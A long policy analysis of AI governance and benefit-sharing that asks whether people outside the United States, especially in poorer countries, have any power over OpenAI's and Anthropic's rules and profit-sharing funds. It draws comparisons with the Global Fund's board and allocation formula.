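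The 29 October 2026 version of the Model Spec kept this arrangement. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the Spec is still the only source of instructions at the highest level of authority. A user in Jakarta can therefore change much of how ChatGPT treats her, but not the limits that apply to everyone.

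The update changed what the public would be commenting on. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it reorganised the guidance around five values so that models could use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The values are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz observes that few people would object to any of them and that they often conflict.

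People disagree about how to resolve those conflicts. Honesty might favour telling the dying father, while care might favour waiting. A survey could find overwhelming support for both values in every country without helping a developer choose between them. Anthis and colleagues ran into this problem when their agents drafted general policies on behalf of simulated people. The agents agreed at the first opportunity in every discussion, so the researchers had them divide a fixed budget instead, where more money for one priority meant less for another. To be useful, a public consultation on the new Spec would also have to include questions about trade-offs.

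OpenAI tries to limit its role as a moral authority. It doesn't want its models to pursue humanity's benefit on their own initiative, because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Instead, the models mostly follow users' instructions within fixed limits. This leaves many choices to individuals, which is an advantage when people disagree. But someone still has to set the limits, and people affected by a conversation they aren't part of can't give the model instructions.

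When Anthropic rewrote its constitution in January 2026, it asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for comments. The constitution gives Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say when people with authority over Claude disagree about safety. Anthropic says this is because it is legally responsible for the model, not because it has any special wisdom. That reason is sound, since a court would hold the company responsible for what Claude does. But the company could keep that responsibility and still bind itself to publish amendments in advance and answer objections, as regulators in many countries must. Beltoft and colleagues assessed the constitution against their own criteria, which include public participation and a visible source for each rule, and judged that it did not cover critical points well enough.

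### Consultation without power

In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein described a ladder of citizen participation. On the lowest rungs, officials stage participation to justify what they have already decided. On the middle rungs, they inform and consult people but needn't act on what they hear. Arnstein called this tokenism. Citizens share or control the decision only on the top rungs.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's exercises gave participants some influence but no power to decide. In a few cases a rule changed, but participants could not make the company adopt a proposal or reconsider one it had refused. A company can also benefit from appearing to consult the public, since it chooses the questions, the sample and the timing, and can then describe its rules as reflecting global input. There is no good evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic ran these studies for show, and OpenAI published its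 data and a long list of its study's weaknesses. Critics argue that the public would have no remedy if a later study were for show.

Governments are open to the same criticism. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares official consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia and concludes that policymakers weren't really listening. But voters in those countries can punish a government that ignores them.

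People may not want companies to run this process. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public opinion in several countries, found that citizens generally preferred public governance to self-regulation by companies, and international approaches to national ones. However, *Lost in Translation* cites a 2023 poll by the research firm Ipsos in which people wanted the companies that develop AI to regulate it. Differences in country, date or wording could explain the conflict. Developers that want to justify keeping control and campaigners who oppose them could each quote the poll that supports their case.

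### Choosing citizens by lottery

Consultation can reach people who have no voice anywhere else, which is the best reply to its critics. Mali's minister spoke at the UN for a military government, but a random sample of Malians could include people whom that government ignores. Respondents can answer anonymously, without a government's nomination, a visa or a position at a charity. Even if they have no vote, their answers could correct a developer's mistaken assumption that users everywhere want the same thing.

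This works only if the sample is random, and an online panel of English readers isn't. The organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change in 2021 sought a more random sample. They picked locations by a lottery weighted by population, had local organisations recruit people nearby, and brought together 100 people from 49 countries, with interpreters. This method costs far more per person than a web survey, but OpenAI and Anthropic can afford it.

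Citizens chosen by lottery could also sit on the body that approves a behaviour document. With a Danish national model in mind, Beltoft and colleagues simulated a committee of 50, half of them developers and half citizens drawn from a population of 1,000. Some citizens were malicious and tried to insert harmful rules, but the process stayed reliable until they made up more than 55% of the population. Giving developers three quarters of the seats made the process safe no matter how many citizens were malicious.

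The second result follows almost directly from the assumption that every simulated developer was honest. If the developers had cared about profit, the results might have favoured more seats for citizens. The finding about workload is more useful. Even with no malicious citizens, hundreds of proposals and complaints were waiting at the end, because the committee could handle only 20 a round. A public body with real authority over a behaviour document would need staff to sort suggestions, and those staff would have considerable power over what the body discussed.

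In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI development. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and governments. Landemore and Tang argue that companies and countries would each prefer a shared slowdown to a dangerous race, but won't slow down unless they trust their rivals to do the same. Independent inspectors could check who was keeping to the agreed pace. But inspections wouldn't reassure a rival government if the companies engaged the inspectors and defined the risk limits, so Landemore and Tang also want a witness that all sides find credible.

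An assembly might be more credible than a company's own panel because its members would hold no shares and answer to no ministry. But the argument depends on the US and Chinese governments preferring a shared slowdown. If either government thought it could win the race safely, or suspected the other of influencing the members, the assembly's verdict would give it little reason to stop. China could also prevent its citizens from taking part freely, which would either leave out a sixth of humanity or fill China's places with people the state had approved.

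A more modest campaign, Citizens' Track on AI, aims to connect local meetings to the UN's annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, the Digital Empowerment Foundation in India and Ugandan Women in AI. The campaign launched a white paper around the Geneva meeting in July 2026 and published recommendations for the next Dialogue at the end of that month. In September it began designing a toolkit that communities could use to run their own assemblies.

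## Who would receive AI's gains, and who sets the shares?

In its 19-country study, OpenAI asked people to rank chatbot replies but didn't ask them how to divide the company's profits. Most proposals for sharing AI's gains would let the companies or the US government decide how to divide them.

The proposals offer money, access to AI, or the capacity to run it independently. Suppose a developer wants to help hospitals in Malawi. It could send money to pay for more nurses, give the nurses free access to its best medical model, or help Malawi build up the chips, data and trained engineers to run and adapt a model even if the company stopped helping. Money can sometimes buy access or capacity, but only if somebody is willing to sell, as COVAX found with vaccines.

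### Five ways to share the money

The table includes the windfall clause, a company's promise to give away part of any enormous future profits, and a bill by US senator Bernie Sanders.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who decides | Who could receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's grants | The Foundation, from its stake in OpenAI | Directors who choose their own successors | Anyone who fits the directors' programmes |
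| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic, in shares | Undecided, but Anthropic owns the fund | Undecided |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | AI companies, in shares | Probably the US government | American citizens |
| Sanders's bill | AI companies, in shares | A seven-member US commission | The American public |
| Windfall clause | Companies that sign it | Undecided | Potentially anyone |

None of the five gives people outside the United States a vote on how to divide the money.

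### The OpenAI Foundation's grants

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, held about 26% of the company after the 2025 restructuring. It has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which includes protecting children, preparing for biological threats and testing models. Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, expected it to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in these fields and in jobs and community programmes.

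That is about 0.6% of the Foundation's $167 billion. A new foundation needs time to hire staff and find good projects, so a slow first year isn't a sign of bad faith. But the sums could become very large. *A Tsunami of AI Philanthropy Money Is Coming. Are You Ready?* (Vota, 2026) calculates that three new AI philanthropies paying out 5% a year would give away about $17 billion annually. By comparison, the Global Fund has $10.8 billion for country grants over three years.

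It isn't possible to work out from the published grants how much has gone outside rich countries. The OpenAI Foundation announces its programmes one at a time and gives no total on its website. Three announcements do give both an amount and a place:

- $50 million for American community groups in 2025.
- $50 million for 163 nonprofits in 35 US states and Washington, D.C., according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).
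- $60 million for weather and crop disease forecasts in South and Southeast Asia and East Africa, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026).

So 38% of this $160 million is meant to help people in poorer countries, but these three programmes may not be typical of the rest.

Money meant to help people in poorer countries may go to organisations elsewhere. Six organisations share the $60 million. Two are American universities, and a third receives its grant through another American university. One of the others is CIMMYT, a maize and wheat research centre based in Mexico. These six may well be the best groups for the job. Randomised trials suggest that timely forecasts help farmers make better decisions, and the programme aims to reach 100 million farmers at a cost of 60 cents each. Farmers can report through a chatbot whether a forecast was right,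 but this gives them no say in whether the money goes to forecasts or to something else, such as fertiliser.

The choice of diseases raises the same issue. Taylor listed Alzheimer's disease first among the Foundation's health priorities, with plans to study how it develops and look for existing drugs that might treat it. For underfunded diseases that kill many people, the Foundation planned to begin with a workshop. Most people with dementia live in low- and middle-income countries, so Alzheimer's research isn't only for the rich. Still, a board with members from Malawi or Pakistan might have put malaria or tuberculosis first.

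### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to its new fund. At the company's May 2026 valuation, those shares would have been worth about $48 billion. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline, but it doesn't have to. If the baseline were $1 trillion, the fund would start with $50 billion. If the company's value then reached $1.5 trillion and the board added the 2%, the fund would own 7%, or $105 billion, so its value would more than double while the company's grew by half.

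Anthropic puts the total share of the company dedicated to the public good at roughly 20%, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). That figure combines the fund with pledges by the founders and employees, some of which the company matches. The many people making these pledges may have very different causes in mind.

Anthropic set up the fund as a limited liability company, which it owns, so that it could switch between forms of giving. This makes it easier to pay individuals directly, but also means no attorney general supervises the fund as a charity. Anthropic did rule out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations in any country.

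Kahn points out that the fund is separate from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Eight days after the announcement, the fund's governance and recipients were still undecided, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026).

The announcement leaves open whether foreigners would benefit. Anthropic's main example is disruption to the labour market, and Kahn reports that the fund might support workers who lose their jobs to automation. A call centre worker in Manila would have as good a claim to that money as one in Ohio, but a Malawian farmer who grows food for her own family would have no claim because she has no paid job to lose.

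### A stake for every American

OpenAI has also proposed sharing the wealth through government. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers ideas as "a starting point for discussion". One is a public wealth fund for "every citizen", including people who own no investments (quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*).

By July 2026 OpenAI was in early talks about giving the US government a stake in the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). The stake could be between 1% and 5%, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) reports that Altman wanted other leading AI companies to contribute 5% too.

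IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) summarises an analysis by Congress's research service of Sanders's bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. Companies covered by the bill would transfer 50% of their equity to a government fund, which would pay the public directly as its holdings gained value. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) adds that some of the money could go to housing. The government would also get voting rights and seats on company boards, giving it power over the aims of AI systems as well as a share of the profits. The research service warned that companies or shareholders could challenge the compulsory transfer as unconstitutional.

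The choice of recipients makes a large difference. This is how far a 5% stake worth $48 billion would go if a fund sold it and divided the money equally:

| Recipients | Number of people | One payment each |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the United States | About 345 million | $140 |
| Everyone in the world | About 8.2 billion | $6 |
| Everyone in extreme poverty | About 800 million | $60 |

Six dollars would change very few lives. For someone living on less than $3 a day, $60 is at least 20 days' income. A larger stake, or stakes in several companies, would raise all three figures in proportion.

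There is a reasonable case for paying Americans first, but it suits Congress better than OpenAI, which says its mission is to benefit all of humanity. Congress answers to American voters and can force American companies to hand over shares, which no world body can do. A fund that pays those voters is also more likely to survive the next election. But a Kenyan who pays for ChatGPT helps raise the value of OpenAI's shares, and under OpenAI's proposal the public's part of that gain would go to Americans. OpenAI could give the US government a stake and offer a second one to an international fund, but it hasn't publicly proposed doing so.

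### The windfall clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, proposed a broader commitment in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A company would sign a binding promise to give away a rising share of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy. In one illustrative schedule, a company gives nothing from profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of the rest.

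World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. A company with $2 trillion in annual profit would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, 1% of the next $1,080 billion (about $11 billion), and 20% of the remaining $800 billion ($160 billion). The total, $171 billion, is nearly 16 times what the Global Fund has for three years of country grants. A company with $200 billion in annual profit would owe $800 million.

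The proposal's main attraction is that companies would commit before anyone knows which of them will win. A company that doubts it will ever earn $2 trillion gives up little by signing today, and all of them have some reason to want the winner to share. But a company could avoid payment by moving profits elsewhere or spending them on growth. AI could also put many people out of work long before any developer's profits reached the threshold. The clause also sets how much a company would give but doesn't specify who would receive it.

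OpenAI once had a similar rule. From 2019 it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and promised everything above the cap to its nonprofit. It dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring, when the nonprofit took ordinary shares instead. The shares have the advantage of being worth something even if OpenAI never makes extraordinary profits, but the exchange removed the guarantee that the nonprofit would receive nearly all of an extreme windfall. The people outside the company whom the guarantee was supposed to benefit had no vote on the change.

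### Free tools and better translation

Giving people access to AI costs companies less than giving them money, because serving one more user costs very little compared with training a model. In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced Horizon1000, which would supply $50 million in funding, technology and support to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda.

Free access is less useful to people whose language the model handles badly. *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) cites a Gates Foundation report that says a model might translate a pregnant Malawian woman's words for "my water has broken" as "I've thrown away water". The coalition has 60 members, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation. The target is for more than 3 billion people to be able to use AI in their own language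 and voice within five years (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026).

The coalition hadn't settled its governance when it launched. Pollard reports that a secretariat will track what each member has promised, and that the Gates Foundation may push members to fill gaps. The foundation would then be both funder and organiser, as it is in global health.

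In the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the members promise to collect data with consent and to invest in local ownership, so that value returns to participating communities. That promise matters because the companies also gain from the data. If Chichewa speakers record thousands of hours of speech and the recordings become free for every developer, an American company can use them to improve a product and sell it in Malawi. Speakers could ask for a licence fee or a free service in return, but they would need a way to bargain as a group.

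### A UN fund for AI

In 2024, a UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI to help countries that lack computing power, data and skills. Governments and companies could contribute money or resources such as computing time. In New Delhi in February 2026, the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, set a target of $3 billion.

That is about 6% of what Anthropic's 5% stake was worth at the May valuation, so one company could pay for the whole fund. But contributions would be voluntary, so even if recipients had half the votes, as at the Global Fund, they couldn't make anyone pay.

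Some proposals would make benefit sharing part of a bargain. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and gained a right to receive help with peaceful nuclear technology. An AI treaty could similarly offer models and computing power to countries that accept safety rules. This would give companies and powerful governments a selfish reason to share. But the bargain would work best with countries that could otherwise build dangerous systems, and Malawi, for example, has no frontier AI programme to give up in return.

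### Open-weight models and national capacity

A country can also get access that doesn't depend on anyone's continued help. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so anyone can download and run the model. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many of the best-known open-weight models, and OpenAI released two in 2025. A hospital in Mozambique that rents an American model loses access if the company leaves. If the hospital downloads an open-weight model, it can keep using the model and train it further on local treatment guidelines.

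A hospital that gets a model's weights for free still needs expensive machines to run it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. Many AI chips hold 80 gigabytes, so the hospital would need at least seven of them, along with reliable electricity and someone to keep them running. Smaller models can run on a single chip but are usually less capable.

Open weights also create safety risks. A developer can't recall them after publishing them, and users can train away the safeguards. The harm may fall on people far from the developer or the user. Open weights also don't give anyone a say in the next model, which the developer may decide not to publish.

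Some people conclude that poorer countries should build their own capacity instead of asking for seats on other people's boards. India's government lets researchers and start-ups rent tens of thousands of AI chips at a subsidised price. A research centre in Chile led work on Latam-GPT, which adapts an open-weight model from Meta to Latin American languages and culture. Countries can share the cost of the project, which few of them would pay for alone.

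Global health supports part of this argument. South Africa can refuse the Global Fund's terms because it pays for most of its own health care, and the richer members of COVAX could buy vaccines elsewhere. Similarly, a country with a decent AI model of its own could reject a bad offer from OpenAI.

But local capacity is hard to sustain. A national model that few people use could end up like Aspen's COVID-19 vaccine plant in South Africa, which had no orders. Most countries would also still depend on imported chips, which the United States can restrict. And capacity at home gives a country no control over frontier models elsewhere. A seat on a board that approves releases might help Kenya stop an American model from helping criminals attack its banks, but a Kenyan chatbot won't. National capacity also belongs first to whoever runs the country, even if that is a general, as in Mali.

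### How the Global Fund divides its money

The Global Fund publishes the formula it uses to divide money among countries, but neither OpenAI's Foundation nor Anthropic has published one. The Global Fund's *Description of the Grant Cycle 8 Allocation Methodology* (2026) explains how the formula applies to the $10.783 billion for country grants from 2026 to 2028.

The Fund first divides the total among three diseases. HIV gets 49.6%, tuberculosis 18.6% and malaria 31.8%, or about $5.35 billion, $2.01 billion and $3.43 billion. For each disease, it then calculates every eligible country's share of the burden. For HIV, that share is based on the number of people living with the virus.

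Next, the Fund multiplies each country's share by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on national income per person. The number is 1 for the poorest countries, starts to fall just above the threshold for lower-middle-income countries, and keeps falling as income rises. Finally, the Fund rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

Suppose only two countries have a disease and the Fund has $70 million to spend on it. Country A is very poor. Country B is richer, with an income weight of 0.5, but has more of the disease.

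| Step | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the disease burden | 40% | 60% |
| Income weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| Burden multiplied by weight | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Rescaled share | 57% | 43% |
| Amount received | $40 million | $30 million |
| Amount by burden alone | $28 million | $42 million |

The income weight moves $12 million from B to A. If the board cut B's weight from 0.5 to 0.4, another $3.75 million would move to A. Nobody can derive the right weight from medical evidence alone, because that weight depends on what richer countries ought to pay for themselves.

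The real formula also caps each country's share at 7.5% of the total, or about $809 million. *Global Fund allocates N1.16tr for HIV, TB, malaria in Nigeria*, in The Guardian (Nigeria), reports an allocation of about $790 million, just below the cap. The Fund also limits sudden cuts and takes some account of other donors' spending. For malaria, it uses figures from 2000 to 2004 for all but five countries, so a government doesn't lose money for having reduced malaria since then.

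The Global Fund (2026) offered South Africa up to $403 million, or about $6 per inhabitant, even though South Africa has more people living with HIV than any other country. It offered Rwanda up to $142 million, or nearly $10 per inhabitant. Rwanda's figure includes money for malaria and South Africa's doesn't, but Rwanda's much lower income also counts in its favour.

### Who set the formula, and where it stops

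Recipients had a real part in setting these shares. Global Fund's *Allocation Methodology for Grant Cycle 8* (2024) describes how the board commissioned an independent evaluation, discussed the options at a retreat and supported moving more money to lower-income countries. A board committee then set the technical details. The full board, where four implementers could have blocked the method, approved it on 21 November 2024 (Global Fund, *Allocation Methodology for the 2026-2028 allocation period (Grant Cycle 8)*, 2024).

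They still couldn't control how much money there was to divide. In 2022, tuberculosis killed 1.2 million people in countries the Fund supports, about twice as many as malaria killed worldwide. The board therefore agreed to raise tuberculosis's share from 18.6% towards 25%, and malaria's towards 35%. To protect people already on HIV treatment, the increases would start only if country grants exceeded $12 billion. Donors gave too little to reach that level, so the shares stayed the same.

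A panel of staff also uses judgment to adjust the formula's results for things such as conflict, gaps in treatment and how well earlier programmes performed. A board committee sees every change, but the full board receives a report only on those above both $5 million and 15%.

A published formula protects recipients only while the institution uses it. The Fund was less open about its emergency cuts to the previous round of grants. The Center for Global Development found no clear public explanation of how the Fund had divided the cuts among countries.

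Djoko Kamgain (2026), in *GC8*, compares countries' allocation letters and argues that politics influenced the Global Fund's latest allocations. India, Guatemala and South Africa faced sharper cuts than poorer countries with heavy disease burdens. But a formula that favours poorer countries would produce much of this pattern by itself. The Global Fund (2026) reports that almost every country's allocation fell and that low-income countries and those in crisis had the smallest cuts, as the board had said it wanted.

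### What an AI formula would measure

There is no agreed measure of who needs a share of AI's gains. The Global Fund can use figures from UN agencies to count people with HIV. An AI fund could count people in extreme poverty, workers who have lost jobs to AI, or people without internet access, and each measure would favour different countries.

Suppose a fund has $90 million for two countries. Country C has 10 million people in extreme poverty and has lost 100,000 jobs to AI. Country D has 2 million people in extreme poverty and has lost 800,000 jobs to AI. If the fund divides the money by poverty, C gets $75 million and D gets $15 million. If it divides the money by lost jobs, C gets $10 million and D gets $80 million. Anthropic's emphasis on the labour market is closer to the second approach, although the company may not have meant to choose between them.

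Jobs lost to AI are also much harder to count than HIV infections. An employer may blame AI for layoffs it had already planned, and AI companies hold much of the data showing which tasks their models now do. If the fund relied on that data, the companies paying into the fund would help determine who qualified.

Even an imperfect formula would let outsiders check a fund's payments against its promises. Anthropic and OpenAI's Foundation could each publish one before giving away any shares. But either could later change its formula alone, whereas implementers can block a change to the Global Fund's formula.

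## Would constituency seats give non-Western publics real power over an AI company?

Constituency seats could give outsiders the power to stop an AI company from rewriting its formula for sharing gains. The best evidence on how such seats might work comes from health boards, where some seats came with a veto and others only let members comment.

### Six tests for a seat

The health boards suggest six questions to ask about any seat:

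- Who picks the representative? The Global Fund's constituencies choose their own members, while the overseers of OpenAI and Anthropic choose one another.
- What does the vote cover? The Global Fund's board decides its strategy, its budget and who runs it. The subsidised countries in COVAX could only advise.
- Can the group block a decision? Four of the Global Fund's ten implementers can. Gavi's five recipient governments are too few to do so alone.
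- Does the group have staff and information? A member who receives 600 pages three weeks before a meeting needs help to read them.
- Does its power survive if funders leave? Recipients at the Global Fund had a full vote on a strategy, and donors then pledged too little to carry it out.
- Who enforces the result? A Swiss federal authority supervises the Global Fund as a foundation, but nobody could make India export the vaccines that COVAX had ordered.

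The table scores five models on each question, from 0 for no power to 2 for strong power. The scores are judgments, and they measure the power of whoever takes part, so a model can score high even if all its participants live in rich countries. Four of the models exist. The fifth, the constituency board, is an imagined company whose charter copies the Global Fund's rules, so that outsiders choose their own board members and vote as a separate group.

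| Test | Company trustees | UN Dialogue | Public consultation | Company giving | Constituency board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the representative? | 0: trustees pick their successors | 1: governments do, including unelected ones | 1: people speak for themselves, but the company picks the sample | 0: recipients have no representative | 2: each constituency picks its own |
| What does the vote cover? | 1: most directors, but not the behaviour document | 0: no vote | 0: no vote | 0: no vote | 2: strategy, budget and leadership |
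| Can participants block a decision? | 1: they can replace directors | 0: they can only object | 0: staff can reject any suggestion | 0: they can only refuse the money | 2: as a separate group |
| Do they have staff and information? | 1: access to the company, but other jobs to do | 1: ministries and a scientific panel, but no company secrets | 0: they see what the company shows them | 0: no published formula | 1: some staff, but fewer than the company |
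| Does their power survive if funders leave? | 1: investors can't withdraw their money, but suppliers and staff can leave | 0: governments can ignore it or stop paying | 0: the company can stop asking | 1: OpenAI's Foundation already owns its stake | 1: as for trustees |
| Who enforces the result? | 1: the company and large stockholders | 0: nobody | 0: nobody | 1: an attorney general, for OpenAI's Foundation only | 1: a court, if the charter lets constituencies sue |

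Adding up the columns would be misleading, because a high score on one question can't make up for a zero on the other. The trustees would have a much higher total than the UN Dialogue, even though nobody in Kenya or Indonesia helps to choose them. Most of the world's governments attend the Dialogue, but it makes no decisions.

The score for the trustees' power to block decisions is the least certain. Anthropic's prospectus gives them no authority over daily management, while Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the Trust can stop company decisions. The constituency board scores best partly because it is hypothetical. A company that agreed to one would bargain over every rule, and small changes can make a large difference.

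### An illustration: two seats out of five

Suppose Anthropic gave outsiders two of the five places on a body like its Long-Term Benefit Trust. African governments would choose one trustee, and a federation of unions and community groups in Asia and Latin America would choose the other. The existing trustees would fill the remaining three places as usual (labeled "ordinary" in the table). Anthropic has not proposed anything like this, but it could make room without dismissing anyone, because one place was vacant as of its final prospectus and trustees serve one-year terms.

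Any three votes pass a motion under a simple majority, but a double majority requires more than half of each group, so two of the three ordinary trustees and both outside trustees must vote in favor.

| Question | Simple majority | Double majority |
|---|---|---|
| How many votes does a motion need? | 3 | 4 |
| Can the three ordinary trustees pass it alone? | Yes | No |
| Can the two outside trustees pass it alone? | No, they need 1 ally | No, they need 2 allies |
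| Can the two outside trustees block it alone? | No, they need 1 ally | Yes |
| Can one outside trustee block it alone? | No, he or she needs 2 allies | Yes |

A double majority makes it easier for outsiders to stop a decision and harder for them to get one through.

Two seats still give outsiders some power under a simple majority. The three ordinary trustees can vote yes or no in eight combinations. In two of these they all agree, and the outsiders' votes make no difference. In the other six, the outsiders decide the result if they vote together. But three people chosen through the same process will probably agree more often than this count suggests. Recipients at the Global Fund also gained most when donors disagreed.

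A single outsider has a veto only because the outside group has two members, so more than half means both. The Global Fund's two-thirds rule would have the same effect. If the rule instead required at least half of each group, both outsiders would have to object to block a motion, and one could pass with two ordinary votes and one outside vote.

A veto could also backfire, because the Trust's main job is to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. If the outside trustees blocked a candidate, the seat would stay empty. The directors elected by the Trust would then lose their majority, as they did during the vacancy in 2026, and power would shift to the founders.

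Letting the outside trustees choose one of the four directors themselves might work better, but that director would have one vote in seven on the company's board. Even if the trustees chose two directors, those two would need two allies to win a vote. According to Zinner, one of the Trust's four seats also has an extra approval requirement, so the trustees may not be free to choose who fills it.

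The right to choose the outside trustees matters more than the number of seats. If the trustees filled the outside seats by majority vote, as they fill the others now, the three ordinary trustees could replace both outsiders after a year. The constituencies would need a written right to choose their own trustees without anyone else's approval. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI* reports that the company's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the board committee that must receive notice of new trustees. That notice would give her time to argue against a constituency's choice, though not the power to veto it.

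Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees can overrule the Trust. If so, they could abolish even a well-designed pair of seats. The outsiders would also need a rule against removing their seats without their consent.

A double majority rule can also be dropped during drafting. GCERF, a fund in Geneva that works to prevent violent extremism, began with a framework that put donors, companies and foundations in one group on its board, and recipient countries and charities in another. If consensus failed, a decision would need a majority of each group. GCERF's *Governance Documents Part 1* (2015) records that its staff proposed starting with a simple majority of everyone present, "for the sake of simplicity". That change would have removed the recipients' separate veto.

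### Where AI companies differ from health funds

The Global Fund has to ask donors for money every three years, whereas Anthropic sells a product. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, more than the $12.68 billion the Global Fund had raised for three years. Seats at an AI company would be more valuable because no donor could make them powerless by pledging less. They would also be harder to win, since the company doesn't need a group of governments' approval to pay its bills.

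AI companies still depend on people who can set conditions. Zinner reports that Anthropic has commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within a year of September 2026. Some suppliers also finance the company. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages, as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. This works a little like an earmark, since Anthropic gets the money only if it uses those chips. Zinner points out that there is no sign of suppliers using their contracts to pressure the company. But the contracts would limit how far outside trustees could slow its growth.

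Aid recipients have leverage over a health fund that customers don't have over an AI company. The Global Fund needs clinics and health ministries to deliver its medicines, but an AI company can offer a chatbot in Malawi without the government's help. Many people there can't even become customers, since Okolo and Raji cite figures showing that only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet. A typist in Lilongwe could lose her job to AI without ever having been a customer. People like her have a stronger claim to a seat than customers do because they have no other way to influence the company, but they also have less bargaining power.

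Members of a health board also share a goal. They argue over whether malaria or HIV should get more money, but they all want to reduce deaths from both. Members of a board that approved a behaviour document would disagree about the goal itself, so they could expect more deadlock than the Global Fund has had.

National security is a further obstacle. Chesterman describes how the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of some advanced models in January 2025. The Trump administration declined to enforce that rule but kept controls on advanced chips. By mid-2026, fears about cyberattacks had led it to set up a voluntary process in which officials examine frontier models before release, using classified tests. A trustee chosen by African governments would probably never see the results. The US government also reviews foreign investments that come with a board seat at a company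 working on critical technology. A seat that came without an investment might fall outside those rules, but officials would still worry about secrets.

The security problem weakens the case for outside seats on decisions about dangerous capabilities. It strengthens the case on other questions, because without those seats the US government would be the only one with inside access. In early 2026 Anthropic clashed with the US Defense Department after Dario Amodei asked it not to use Claude for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. People in countries where American forces operate had no part in that dispute, even though they had a stake in its outcome.

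Speed also matters, mainly in emergencies. A board that meets a few times a year can't decide within hours whether to withdraw a model that is helping criminals, but it could approve a new behaviour document, choose a trustee or set a formula for sharing money.

### What outsiders could bargain with

Recipients got seats on the Global Fund's board when it was founded. OpenAI and Anthropic already have boards, so outsiders would need some way to make the companies change them.

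In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) want governments to act while companies are still developing the most powerful systems. They propose that countries form coalitions, advised by expert study groups, to press AI companies and Western governments. Researchers and campaigners would encourage their counterparts in rich countries to do the same. They doubt that national bans would work, because people can get around them with a virtual private network and the data centres may be abroad. They also argue that training a finished model on local data does little to change what it has learned to treat as wrong.

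Okolo and Raji describe regional efforts that could support such a coalition. The African Union released a nonbinding AI strategy in 2024, which they see as a foundation for a binding regional agreement.

Other proposals start from international rules. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls for a UN-centred system and criticises export controls as part of a "zero-sum game mindset". The conference is a Chinese-led organisation, and Chinese institutions wrote the text with contributions from companies including Alibaba and Tencent. China would gain from looser export controls even if countries such as Malawi got no more say over AI.

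In *The prerequisite for AI global governance*, Viveros Álvarez argues that AI governance can't be legitimate unless the Global South has a meaningful part in it. She adds that inclusion is practically necessary because AI crosses borders. Chesterman thinks this practical argument may be the best one for wider participation, since rules that leave out much of the world may fail. But the argument gives the most influence to countries where someone could build or hide a dangerous system, and the poorest countries are rarely among them.

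Moral arguments may persuade some executives, but a company is more likely to give up a seat if refusing would harm it. Outsiders could apply that pressure in several ways.

In 2023 Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy controls and an age check. Italy has fewer than 60 million people, but it has rich customers and the backing of European law. Okolo and Raji put the share of Africans who use the internet at 37%, or about 555 million people, more than the population of the European Union. But the EU's economy is roughly seven times as large as Africa's, so a company would lose much less money by leaving Africa. When Nigerian regulators fined Meta about $290 million, the company warned that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in the country.

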